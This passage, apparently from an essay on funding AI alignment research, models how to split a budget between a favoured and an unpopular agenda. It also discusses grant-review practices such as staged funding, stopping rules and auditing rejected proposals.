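Alignment adds two difficulties. Unlike a venture capitalist, who eventually finds out which companies succeeded, an alignment funder may not find out which agenda was right. Some failures could also do harm as well as waste money. Karnofsky's advice to consider both the best and the worst plausible cases is a start, but a funder would have to apply it to each agenda separately. The argument justifies accepting a high failure rate only if success would be recognisable and failure fairly harmless, and it doesn't justify favouring an agenda merely because it is unpopular.

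It also doesn't settle how much to spend on long shots. Later in 2016 Open Philanthropy explained that when it couldn't compare grants in different causes, it often gave substantially to each, up to the point where more money would achieve much less. If funders applied this rule to research agendas, the split would depend on where that point is for each agenda.

### Splitting $100 million

Suppose a funder has $100 million to split between two agendas. The favoured one has a 60% chance of being right and the heterodox one has a 10% chance. They can't both be right, so there is a 30% chance that neither is. If an agenda is right, spending *x* on it succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−*x*/*s*), where *s* is roughly how much can be spent before returns fall off. Spending *s* on the right agenda gives a 63% chance of success, and spending twice as much gives 86%.

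As in Kitcher's model, the best split is where another dollar would add the same amount to either agenda. If the favoured agenda gets *x*, that means 0.6e^(−*x*/*s*) = 0.1e^(−(100 − *x*)/*s*), with money in millions, which gives

*x* = (100 + *s* ln 6) / 2

If *s* is $10 million, the favoured agenda should get $59 million and the heterodox one $41 million. If *s* is $50 million, the split is $95 million to $5 million, and if *s* is above about $56 million, the heterodox agenda should get nothing. The table gives the overall chance of success for several splits.

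| Favoured / heterodox ($ million) | *s* = $10 million | *s* = $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 60.0% | 51.9% |
| 95 / 5 | 63.9% | 52.0% |
| 80 / 20 | 68.6% | 51.2% |
| 59 / 41 | 69.7% | 47.2% |
| 50 / 50 | 69.5% | 44.2% |

How fast returns diminish can matter more than how likely the heterodox agenda is to be right. With *s* at $10 million, cutting the agenda's chance of being right from 10% to 2% lowers its ideal share only from $41 million to $33 million. Keeping the chance at 10% but raising *s* to $50 million lowers the share from $41 million to $5 million. Yet arguments about unpopular agendas are mostly about whether they are right.

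*s* is very hard to estimate. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models how an AI company should divide its computing power, describes the productivity of safety research as unknown. A funder who can't choose between the two values in the table could split the money 80 to 20 and end up about one percentage point below the best result in either case.

Other people's spending also changes the best split. Suppose *s* is $50 million, and AI companies and other donors have already put $100 million into the favoured agenda. The funder should give about 45% of its money to the favoured agenda and 55% to the heterodox one, and a funder with only $10 million should give everything to the heterodox one. Cheap AI research can have the same effect. Suppose it lowers *s* to $10 million for the favoured agenda but leaves it at $50 million for the heterodox one, because nobody can score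 the heterodox agenda's results automatically. The best split is again about 45% to 55%, because the favoured agenda needs less money, which leaves more for work that still depends on people.

The model leaves out deadlines and harmful projects. It also assumes that the first dollar is always the most productive, whereas a real agenda may achieve little until it has a few people. The 60% and 10% figures would probably have to come from people who work on the favoured agenda.

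### Practices worth adopting

Reviewers could estimate separately how likely an agenda is to be right and how valuable it would be if it were. Someone who gives an agenda a 10% chance of being right may still want it funded, as in the budget above, but a single overall score hides this. Asking for both estimates on the same form may not be enough, because there is moderate evidence that reviewers let one judgment affect another. Gallo and Schmaling's reviewers let a risk in one part of a proposal affect how they rated the rest. A funder could put the two questions to different people, and tell those who judge the value to assume the agenda is right. Nobody has tested whether this leads to better grants.

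Funders could give every proposal the same mix of reviewers who work close to its subject and reviewers who work further away. This practice has the best support of any here, because in Boudreau's randomised experiment the experts closest to a subject gave lower scores. In alignment, the distant reviewers could be mathematicians, economists or security researchers with no stake in the field's disputes. The evidence supports using the same mix for every proposal, for fairness, but doesn't show which mix is best.

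Funders could pay for unpopular agendas in stages, starting with the cheapest test that could change a sceptic's mind. Suppose ten agendas each have a 10% chance of being right, and each needs $10 million. Funding them all costs $100 million and supports one right agenda on average. Now suppose the first $1 million for each agenda pays for a test that 80% of right agendas and 10% of wrong ones pass, and only those that pass get the other $9 million. The funder then spends about $25 million on average and supports 0.8 right agendas, or about $32 million per right agenda. But if 50% of right agendas and 40% of wrong ones pass, the cost is about $94 million per right agenda, hardly better than funding everything. Staging is therefore well supported in theory only where good tests exist.

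Grantmakers have some experience with funding work in stages. According to Hazell, they can make the second half of a grant conditional on milestones, and Open Philanthropy first gave $250,000 to what became MATS when the program was still a student side project. MATS is a single success, though, chosen by a supporter of grantmaking. The applicant and a sceptic should agree on the test before the work begins, and the grant should be large enough to complete it. Where AI agents can run the test, it may cost only tens of thousands of dollars.

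A funder who backs long shots also needs a stopping rule. The grant agreement could name a date, the results that would end support, and someone outside the agenda to judge them. It should distinguish a failed prediction from a test that nobody has managed to run yet. The evidence for any particular date is weak. HHMI's results suggest that three years may be too short for open-ended work, but they come from exceptional biologists. A funder can also apply a rule to its whole portfolio. Suppose it expects one in ten of its long shots to succeed. Twenty failures in a row would then have a 12% chance of happening, compared with 82% if the true success rate were one in a hundred. Such a run should make the funder doubt its judgement, but only if it would have recognised a success.

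Finally, funders could follow up on the proposals they reject. They would keep each one with its scores and the reason for refusal, separating "we think this is wrong" from "we had no time to look". After two or three years, people who don't share the funder's views would examine a random sample. This would be more systematic than the search for missed grants that Favaloro described at Open Philanthropy. No study shows that following up improves later decisions. The argument for it is that funders otherwise see only the mistakes among the projects they funded. If 3% of rejected proposals had turned out to be valuable, a random sample of only 100 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. The reviewers would still have to recognise it, and some projects will never have happened for lack of money, so the funder might also give small grants to a few rejected applicants chosen by lot.
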